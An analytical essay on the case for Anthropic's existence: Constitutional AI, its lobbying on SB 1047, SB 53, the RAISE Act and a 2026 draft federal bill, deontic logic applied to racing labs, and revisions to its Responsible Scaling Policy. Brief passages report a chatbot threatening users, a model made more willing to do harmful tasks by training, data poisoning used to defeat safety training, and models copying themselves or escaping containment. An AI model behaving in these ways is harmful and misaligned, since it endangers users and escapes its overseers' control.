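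Other researchers train models to reason about the document itself. *SIGMA* (2026) trained a model on its own reasoning about a specification of how it should behave. Training on single questions about dilemmas also improved the model's behavior as an agent over many steps, and specifications that explained their rules worked best. But when the researchers rewarded the model only for following the specification, it became more willing to carry out harmful tasks than before training. They had to add a rubric to get broad improvements.

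Beltoft and colleagues note that AI feedback can be no better than the model giving it, and that people can get around safety training by poisoning a model's training data. The first limit matters most for Anthropic's original purpose, because Bai and colleagues wanted AI to help supervise systems that people can no longer judge for themselves. A supervisor with poor judgment would pass its mistakes on to those systems.

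### Whether safer models speed up AI

Some critics of safety research argue that methods for making models behave also make them more useful. Companies can sell a chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult people, and they spend the revenue on building stronger models. Constitutional AI provides evidence for this. In an April brief, Anthropic (2023) presented the method as a "win-win situation" that made models both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF did. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF, and notes that developers now use related techniques throughout the later stages of training.

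The evidence is mixed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes a loss of helpfulness and cites a small Llama model that broke down when researchers trained it on the additional synthetic data. But that loss is relative to a model that will help with anything, which a large company could hardly sell to the public.

The fullest debate about this charge concerns RLHF, which did far more to make chatbots commercially viable. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, defended his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions, and that more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. He thought that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it was worth money, and that imitating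 good human answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would have been more abrupt when they caught up.

Christiano also wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits. Habryka found this baffling because ChatGPT had recently come out, and he thought RLHF was the main difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. He said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users and had made it easy for many more people to try, and that the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

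They then found that they had been defining investment differently. Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano accepted. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed closer to eight to sixteen. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which on his numbers would be at least four to eight weeks. In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

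Habryka believed, based on Gwern's guesses, that Microsoft had trained its Bing chatbot without RLHF, and he took the chatbot's threats against users as a sign that a company could not make a viable product that way. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as much. One badly behaved chatbot can't settle whether a viable product needs RLHF, especially when outsiders are guessing how Microsoft trained it.

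Another critic offered Christiano a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it had done harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right about the logic. Suppose a method does *b* points of good and *c* points of harm for each month the world has it, and that others would have published it *T* months later. Then

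- effect of publishing now = *T* × (*b* − *c*)

If others were close to publishing the same method, *T* is small, which reduces both the harm and the benefit of publishing it. A defender of Anthropic therefore can't dismiss the harm of publishing Constitutional AI on the grounds that someone else would have published it anyway, and still claim the full benefit.

Constitutional AI probably sped up AI development less than RLHF did. By December 2022 companies already had RLHF, and one that wanted a better-behaved chatbot could hire more people to judge its answers. The new method saved them money and made their models less evasive. DeepSeek's experience suggests that the method became more commercially valuable as models got better at judging, so the harm from publishing it may have grown over time. But better judging also makes the method more useful for safety, and this particular worry doesn't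 seem strong enough to justify keeping it private.

### Whether it took a frontier lab

Publishing the method could have been the right decision even if it adds little to the case for Anthropic's existence. How much a benefit supports a lab's existence depends on whether anyone else would have provided it, and how much later.

Others could have developed the idea without Anthropic. Bai and colleagues described earlier work on self-criticism and feedback in ordinary language as "very similar" to the first stage of their method. That work included a 2021 paper by university and nonprofit researchers and a 2022 paper by a team at OpenAI. DeepMind had already trained a chatbot called Sparrow with a list of written rules. Anthropic combined these approaches and showed that they worked together.

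The experiments also didn't need the largest models. Anthropic's had 52 billion parameters, while GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but by the summer of 2022 Meta and an international group of researchers had each made a model as large as GPT-3 available to outside researchers. But most universities lacked a model already trained to be helpful, the money to pay crowdworkers for thousands of hours, and the engineering to run reinforcement learning at that scale. Still, larger models were better at recognizing harm, so an experiment with a much smaller one might have looked like a failure.

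Later academic work gives some idea of what a small group could have found. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-criticism on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Self-criticism significantly reduced harm in the Llama-based models and helped less in the others. Chacón Menke and Tan had Anthropic's paper to work from and much better small models than existed in 2022, so their results don't show that a university could have developed the method first.

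Universities can produce training methods that the industry adopts. In 2023, Stanford researchers published Direct Preference Optimization, a simpler alternative to standard RLHF. Alibaba used it in both stages of its preference training, according to the Qwen2 report, which also describes the company's use of constitutions.

A rival lab is the more likely substitute for Anthropic, since OpenAI and DeepMind had the models, workers and engineers. Both also published safety methods. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) places two 2024 papers by OpenAI teams in the line of work that began with Constitutional AI. Their dates don't show whether OpenAI would have written them just as soon without Anthropic's example.

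How much credit Anthropic's existence gets depends on what its founders would otherwise have done. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, developed the main ideas with colleagues, and they might have published something similar at nearly the same time if they had stayed at OpenAI. Suppose that having the method is worth one point a month on balance. If Anthropic had kept it private, a rival might have taken a year to publish an equivalent, so publishing was worth 12 points. If the founders would have stayed at OpenAI and published two months later, Anthropic's existence gets credit for only 2 of those points. If they would have left the industry, it might get all 12.

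Anthropic deserves even less credit for the method when the comparison is a world with no frontier labs at all. Much of the method's value lies in making powerful chatbots behave well, and that world would have fewer of them.

The same test gives a different result for the software flaws that Mythos Preview found, because no university could have built that model. But Anthropic expected its rivals to catch up within a year, so in this case the company's existence contributed a short head start and the choice to let defenders go first.

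## Supporting or opposing a bill

When a lab publishes a safety method, its rivals can ignore it. They can't ignore a law, so a lab's position on a bill may matter more than anything it does with its own models. It is also harder to judge. People who praise or blame a company's lobbying tend to merge four judgments:

- whether the bill was good
- whether the company's position was right, given what it knew
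- whether that position changed the outcome
- whether it served the company's own interests

A company's position on a bill, its motives and its effect on the outcome are separate things to judge. A company can back a good bill for selfish reasons without affecting whether it passes, or sincerely oppose a bad bill and still do harm if a worse one replaces it. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, is the best case for showing this because Anthropic explained its position in two long public letters.

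### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers who spent less than $100 million would have had almost no obligations. The developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety and security protocol for preventing "critical harm", which Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* describes as mass casualties or incidents causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer would also have had to keep the ability to shut the model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

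In the version legislators were considering in July, a new state agency called the Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance on these plans. The state could have sued a company for large penalties over a poor plan even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement" and objected to it more than to anything else in the bill.

Experts disagreed about whether the bill was good. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that no company would need a license or the government's permission to train a model. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thought it had substantial problems both before and after Wiener amended it.

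### What Anthropic asked for

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill in its current form but would if legislators made all the changes it requested. If they made only some, it "may or may not support the bill". The company argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe good practice. It had spent months writing its own Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It therefore wanted companies to write and publish their own plans, and the state to punish them mainly if a bad plan contributed to an actual catastrophe.

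Wiener amended the bill in August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with two accounts of the amendments. One is *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, who worked for a group that supported the bill, and the other is Anthropic's later description.

| Anthropic's request in July | Did it get the change? |
|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe | Partly. Fines only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk, but the attorney general could still seek court orders earlier |
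| After a catastrophe, courts consider the quality of the company's plan | Yes |
| No Frontier Model Division | Partly. An existing agency took over its main duties and gained the power to bind auditors |
| No rule requiring uniform prices for computing and models | Yes |
| No duty on cloud companies to check who their large customers are | No |
| Narrower protection for whistleblowers | Partly, for contractors |
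| No penalty of perjury | Yes |
| No duties for those who make only small changes to another company's model | Yes, if they spend under $10 million |
| 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | No |

The amendments limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal could have allowed a company to be punished for lying about its safety plan before anyone was hurt. Under the amended bill, as Calvin describes it, a company would not have been fined for a lie that created no imminent risk, though a court could have ordered the company to stop.

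### The August letter and the veto

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 about the new version of the bill, but did not ask him to sign it. The company considered the bill "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this. It praised the requirement that companies have safety plans and tell the truth about them, and said the burden on a company like itself was manageable. It still worried about the auditing rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders.

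The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it, according to Fortune (2024).

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model for something risky.

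### A bill weakened or a bill improved

A 2025 critic of Anthropic argues that the company watered down a strong bill, got nearly everything it wanted, and then failed to endorse the result. The critic notes that advocates in Sacramento state their position in a letter's subject line so the governor's staff can sort it. Anthropic wrote "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" there in July, but in August it gave only the bill's number and author. So the company could tell its safety-minded employees that it favored the bill, and tell investors such as Amazon that it had never supported it.

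The letters contradict some of the critic's other charges. Anthropic wanted to keep enforcement before harm in three situations, and the first point of its own proposal was to make companies write safety plans. It wanted to narrow the protection for whistleblowers, not abolish it. It had promised to support the bill only if it got every change, so it did not break a promise in August.

Anthropic's claim in August that the bill was "halfway" between the original and its own version is harder to defend. A count of the requests in the table would roughly support it, but the largest changes were ones Anthropic had requested. The critic counted only one request as a complete failure, overlooking the request about the rule for cloud companies. That request deserves attention because the rule would hardly have affected Anthropic but would have affected Amazon, its investor and computing supplier.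 Anthropic justified the request by saying that the rule duplicated federal requirements and had little to do with the safety of developers.

Defenders can reply that Anthropic made the bill workable and then helped it. Opponents said that the rules would cripple the industry and that Congress should handle the matter. Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, told the governor that the burden was feasible and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. Wiener himself called the changes he had accepted "very reasonable", according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

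Whether the amendments were worth making depends on what they removed and how much they improved the bill's chances. If a bill would be worth *B* if enacted and has a probability *p* of enactment, its expected value is *p* × *B*. For a bill worth 10, an amendment that removes 40% of the value breaks even if it raises the chance of enactment from 30% to 50%, because 0.3 × 10 and 0.5 × 6 are both 3. Critics think the amendments lowered *B* and barely changed *p*. Anthropic thought the provisions it wanted to remove would lock companies into poor practices, in which case removing them raised *B* as well.

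Anthropic's case for removing them was weakest for the worst disasters. A company that fears a ruinous lawsuit will try to avoid an accident that costs $500 million. But no court can make a company pay for human extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could cost more than a company owns. Anthropic presented skeptics' freedom to "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril, as an advantage, but the peril would mostly fall on other people. Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophes helps only if the state can foresee one, which is difficult when companies decide for themselves what to test.

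The amendments also seem to have won few votes. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1 in May, and fewer senators supported the bill after Wiener weakened it, although the campaign against it had grown by then. Newsom was the real obstacle, and his main stated objection was to a threshold based on size. Anthropic had not asked to abandon that threshold, and in July it had proposed letting the state raise it so that the law would cover fewer models. Governors don't always give their real reasons for a veto, but nothing in Newsom's message suggests that a warmer letter from Anthropic would have changed his mind.

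That is a judgment about the outcome, which nobody at Anthropic could have known in August. The company believed that the bill would probably do more good than harm, that AI could enable catastrophic misuse within one to three years, and that Congress would not act soon enough. Given those beliefs, it should have asked the governor to sign. Nobody is ever certain that a bill will work, and Anthropic could have asked him plainly to sign while listing the same concerns. Its August letter was better than silence and much better than OpenAI's opposition, but an explicit request to sign would have been better.

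### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The new bill required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it did not create liability for catastrophes. Unlike SB 1047, it also did not require a developer to be able to shut its model down, according to a California State Assembly analysis. According to a later Assembly analysis, amendments gave lighter duties to developers with less than $500 million in revenue and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm.

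Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed it, and Newsom signed it that month. This time the company's support was clear, but the bill required much less. In its 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval, and it had asked for stronger incentives as well. By that standard, SB 53 was only half of what was needed. Endorsing it was still right, because the realistic alternative in California that autumn was no law.

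Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53, since it already published a safety plan and the law would make less open rivals do the same. It is also hard to say how much the endorsement mattered. The title of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* suggests why Newsom would sign this bill after vetoing the last one. Critics who say Anthropic backs only mild rules can cite SB 53, but Anthropic's support for a mild rule doesn't make the rule bad.

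In June 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that New York's RAISE Act could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for their models. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that Clark was repeating a falsehood lobbyists were spreading about startups, and that courts would reserve the largest fines for severe violations.

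Bores was right about startups. Clark might have meant smaller frontier labs, which can spend $100 million on a model long before they earn much, but few readers would have understood him that way. The 2025 critic calls the remark a lie, but we can't tell from the words alone whether Clark knew it was misleading. Even if he didn't, he was a policy expert writing about a bill's most important threshold, so he should have got it right.

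A bill may need changes even if an argument against it is false. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating a version closer to SB 53. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei listed it among the laws Anthropic had helped pass, along with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic may have helped pass the final version, but people who remember Clark's remarks have some reason to be surprised by the claim.

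### The draft federal bill of 2026

Amodei also wrote in that essay that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted binding rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory technical testing for frontier models. The same month, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless Congress passed a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

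Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override, or preempt, state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic then circulated its own draft bill among congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators to assess the risks of frontier models, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Critics expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

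To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

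The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, the three state laws that Amodei had said Anthropic helped to pass. The FRONTIER Act would also override them, but Anthropic's draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk as well. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

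This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own statements. Aviation regulators can ground an unsafe type of aircraft without first winning a lawsuit. In 2024, Anthropic argued against prescriptive rules but told Newsom they might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years". The draft appeared just over two years later and ruled out such rules until Congress passed another law.

Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want judges involved. In June the government had forced it to switch off Fable 5 with little explanation. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it a serious problem when the government uses powers never designed for frontier AI to act against a company without due process. But judges can protect a company from arbitrary orders while weighing the danger to the public, so this reason doesn't explain why the draft mentioned only the harm of blocking a model.

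Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language for a few offices that had asked for it, and that it left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people treat a circulated bill as a statement of what its author wants, so a weak one lowers expectations for everyone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised by October 20 to revise the draft.

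On December 7 Amodei said he had not read the text. He also said his team had gone too far by producing a complete document and that the preemption language was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He insisted that Anthropic's position had not changed. His account makes deliberate deception less likely, but it doesn't improve the decision. A company that believes its technology could kill large numbers of people should have its chief executive read a bill on the subject before it goes to Congress.

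Amodei's reply, which 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology, 2026) published in Chinese, also contained commitments that people can check. He said Anthropic would support internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to employees', waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and powers to delay or block dangerous models. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He had published these principles a week earlier, as Democrats prepared to take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The draft's effect on federal law is still unknown. If Congress takes up a bill with these five elements in 2027, Anthropic will have to say whether it supports the bill.

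### Why bills are a hard test

Someone who thinks no frontier lab should exist can still be glad when Anthropic supports a bill requiring waiting periods, because the bill would slow Anthropic along with everyone else. They might even value Anthropic's support more than an activist's, since legislators who hear that a rule is impossible to follow will listen to a lab that says it can comply. They could also reasonably oppose a mild bill that Anthropic supports, for fear that Congress would pass it and consider the problem solved.

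Companies can also support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. This is economically plausible, because a fixed cost takes a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. If following a law cost every company $50 million, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%.

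Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to do the opposite by favoring rules that slow frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. The record mostly supports him. SB 1047 exempted cheaper models, and SB 53 had lighter rules for companies with less revenue. But exemptions don't help a rival just above the threshold, and they can't show whether Anthropic would accept a rule that was harder on it than on OpenAI or Google.

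Sacks thinks Anthropic wants heavy regulation to keep competitors out, while Hashim, reflecting a suspicion in the safety movement, thinks it wants light regulation to protect itself. The leaked draft fits Hashim's account better because it lets evaluators certify themselves, which a company trying to burden its competitors would be unlikely to want. But even a rule that suits Anthropic may be good for the public. Kahn points out that large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few diners want to abolish the rules because they favor chains.

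Anthropic has long argued that being at the frontier gives it influence over federal policy, so its effect on the law counts toward the case for its existence. It may have done more for federal regulation by building Mythos, an alarming model, than by anything it wrote to legislators. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos had motivated her to support the bill she negotiated with Obernolte.

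## What a lab ought to do if it ought not to exist

Many people who wish Anthropic did not exist also tell it how to behave. They want it to test its models for longer, support stricter bills and keep its safety promises. These positions are consistent, because advising a company on how to race does not mean accepting that it should race. Philosophers met the same apparent conflict decades ago in the logic of ordinary duties, and their solution applies here. Another of their puzzles, about a professor who puts off his work, shows how a lab's later conduct can bear on whether anyone should have founded it.

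### Duties that follow a wrong

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbors. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. In fact, he does not go.

All of this can be true at once, but it caused trouble in deontic logic, the logic of what people ought to do. In the standard system, if the man ought to go, and ought to tell his neighbors if he goes, then he ought to tell them. But since he is not going, he also ought not to tell them. The system had no good way to express a conditional duty, which is what someone ought to do in a given situation, even one they ought not to have caused. Such duties are common. For example, a driver who causes an accident ought to stop and call an ambulance.

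James Forrester published a more alarming example in 1984. With names added, it runs as follows:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering Jones.
6. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

The conclusion relies on a standard rule of deontic logic: if you ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, you ought to do the other too. The rule usually seems harmless. For example, it implies that someone who ought to pay the rent on Friday ought to pay the rent. But here it implies that someone who ought to kill mercifully ought to kill.

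Suppose a lab ought not to race but is racing anyway. If it races, it ought to race carefully, by testing its models thoroughly and guarding them against theft. Since it is racing, it ought to race carefully. It can't race carefully without racing, so it ought to race. By this reasoning, a critic who says Anthropic ought to run longer safety tests must also accept that Anthropic ought to race.

The usual repair is to write the conditional duty as O(careful | racing), which means that the lab is careful in the best of the situations where it races. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world scores 100 if the lab does not race, 90 if it races carefully and 70 if it races carelessly. The best situation overall is the one without racing, so the lab ought not to race. The best situation with racing is the careful one, so O(careful | racing) is also true, and the two duties do not conflict.

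This blocks the inference from "if the lab races, it ought to race carefully" and "the lab is racing" to the unconditional claim "the lab ought to race carefully". The duty to be careful stays conditional on racing. Under that condition, the rule about entailment gives only O(racing | racing), which means that the lab races in the best situations where it races. That is trivially true and isn't a recommendation to race, so telling a lab to be careful does not concede that it should be racing.

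The repair has a drawback, because people who give advice often want to drop the condition. Someone who sees Smith raise an axe wants to tell him what to do now. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggested in 1975 that the condition drops away only when the person can no longer change it. Smith can still put down the axe, so he ought, without qualification, to put it down.

Anthropic's leaders are in Smith's position because they could still leave the race. They do have a duty to be careful, but a critic can always add that they should stop. An engineer who runs safety tests at the company can't stop it from racing, so her work has to take the racing as given, and she ought to run the tests well. She could resign, but that is a different choice. The same advice can therefore be conditional for the chief executive, who ought to be careful if the company races, and unconditional for the engineer.

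### Professor Procrastinate

Conditional duties cover how a lab should behave once it exists, so they don't settle whether founders should start one when they are unsure how they will behave later. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed this kind of choice in a 1986 paper, using the example of Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than declining and letting the editor ask someone else.

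Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him and only his own habits stand in the way. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because of what he would actually do after accepting. Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, agreed that he ought to accept and write the review, but denied that he therefore ought to accept. Their view rejects the entailment rule behind Forrester's puzzle, since accepting and writing entails accepting.

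The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people from duties because of their own faults. Under actualism, a lazy professor may decline a review that a diligent one would have to accept. But if Procrastinate accepted, as possibilism requires, the editor would be left without a review. It seems better to tell him to decline and to blame him for being someone who wouldn't write it.

Suppose a new AI lab would do good only if it later paused when its models became too dangerous. Give the world 70 points without the lab, 90 with a lab that pauses when it needs to, and 50 with a lab that doesn't. A possibilist will say that the founders ought to start it and then pause. If they fail to pause, that is a further wrong, but starting the lab was still right. An actualist will say that they should start it only if they would in fact pause. Since they can't be certain of that, they have to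 work with a probability *p*:

- start the lab if 90*p* + 50(1 − *p*) > 70, which means if *p* is more than 0.5

Anyone who judges whether a lab should exist by comparing outcomes has to take the actualist's view of its conduct, because they are comparing the world without the lab to the world with the lab as it actually behaves. A possibilist can consistently say that the founders chose rightly and that their choice made the world worse.

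Dario Amodei's case for Anthropic has this form. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated his hope that careful work by Anthropic would start a "race to the top". "If our company operated in this way," he wrote, it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it. He added that Anthropic's record so far supports the strategy. Anyone who accepts his argument has to keep checking the record, because a company that stopped operating this way would lose its justification.

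A single decision can therefore change the judgment about whether a lab should exist, both through its effects and as evidence of what the lab will do later. A short pause may not make anyone much safer, but it may give outsiders good evidence about whether the lab would stop in an emergency.

Procrastinate could also try to make himself reliable by giving the editor $5,000 to keep if the review is late. If that would get him to write it, even an actualist should tell him to accept. A lab that publishes a promise to pause, years before it has to pause, is trying to do something similar.

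### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's version of the deposit was its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on September 19, 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

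Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic could train an ASL-3 model only once it could protect the model from thieves other than governments, and could release it only after experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. If the company's models improved faster than its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, describes this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the RSP.

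Anthropic also addressed the excuse that rivals are just as dangerous. It would judge a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI, so that its own model would not seem harmless just because another company's was risky too. It explained in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. The footnote was about measuring risk, but its reasoning applies equally to decisions about pausing.

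Anthropic had promised to pause unless it first changed the promise by the proper procedure. When it announced the policy, it called it an early iteration and said that the board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Some freedom to revise was sensible, because nobody in 2023 could write good rules for models that did not exist yet. But the company would be most tempted to use that freedom when the promise became hard to keep.

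A revision in October 2024 kept the central commitment but weakened one trigger. Under the first version, a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself required ASL-3 safeguards, but after the revision it required only further testing and faster preparation.

### The disputed changes of 2025

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always know what the next level required. It dropped this promise on March 31, 2025. On its page of updates, Anthropic (2026) describes that revision as minor and mentions a new commitment to review all its thresholds from time to time, but does not mention the promise this commitment replaced. Anthropic did disclose the change in the change log at the back of the policy, where it explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels.

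On May 14 Anthropic made another change, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual skill and access trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

The 2025 critic of Anthropic counts these among several commitments that the company weakened without properly admitting it. One reader objected that people who run labs sometimes have to change their minds, and that a good critic would ask whether they had done so here before accusing them of deceit.

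After the release of Opus 4, an article accused Anthropic of breaking its promise to define ASL-4. Someone who appears to work for the company called this false, because the policy set out thresholds for ASL-4 and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against them. The two sides were relying on different parts of the 2023 text. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for ASL-4, which it could reasonably say it had done. But it had also promised to define ASL-4 itself, and had explained that a level was primarily "a specific set of safety measures". The measures for ASL-4 were still mostly missing. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its higher levels were "largely undefined".

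The critics are therefore right that Anthropic never did all it had promised. Whether it broke the promise is more of a technical question, because it withdrew the promise seven weeks before releasing Opus 4. The direct harm was probably small, since Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections. But the promise would have forced the company to plan ahead, and readers of the update page would not have learned that Anthropic had withdrawn it.

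Anthropic had a reason for the change on insiders, too. It was mainly worried that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make weapons, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through a theft by one of a few employees. This is plausible, though a single thief could sell a model to many people. The timing looks bad, because relaxing a standard eight days before having to meet it makes people suspect that the company couldn't. But that is also when staff would be most likely to notice that a requirement made little sense, and outsiders can't tell which happened.

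Neither change altered the promise to pause. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

### The 2026 revision

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on February 24, 2026. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now in the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when it will hold back because of what its competitors are doing:

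| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
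| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No commitment to delay |

The appendix does not list the situation in the last row, which is the one people who worry about a race think about most. In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. It called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. But every company has that freedom, and the original policy was meant to require Anthropic to pause.

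The commitments to delay are also limited to "highly capable" models. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress became twice as fast as it had been without much help from AI, plausibly because AI was doing the research.

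According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, which is narrower than overall capability, and compared it with a year in which AI was already helping. Its estimate therefore can't be compared directly with the threshold, though it sounds close. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current, so it would have to apply that version's definitions.

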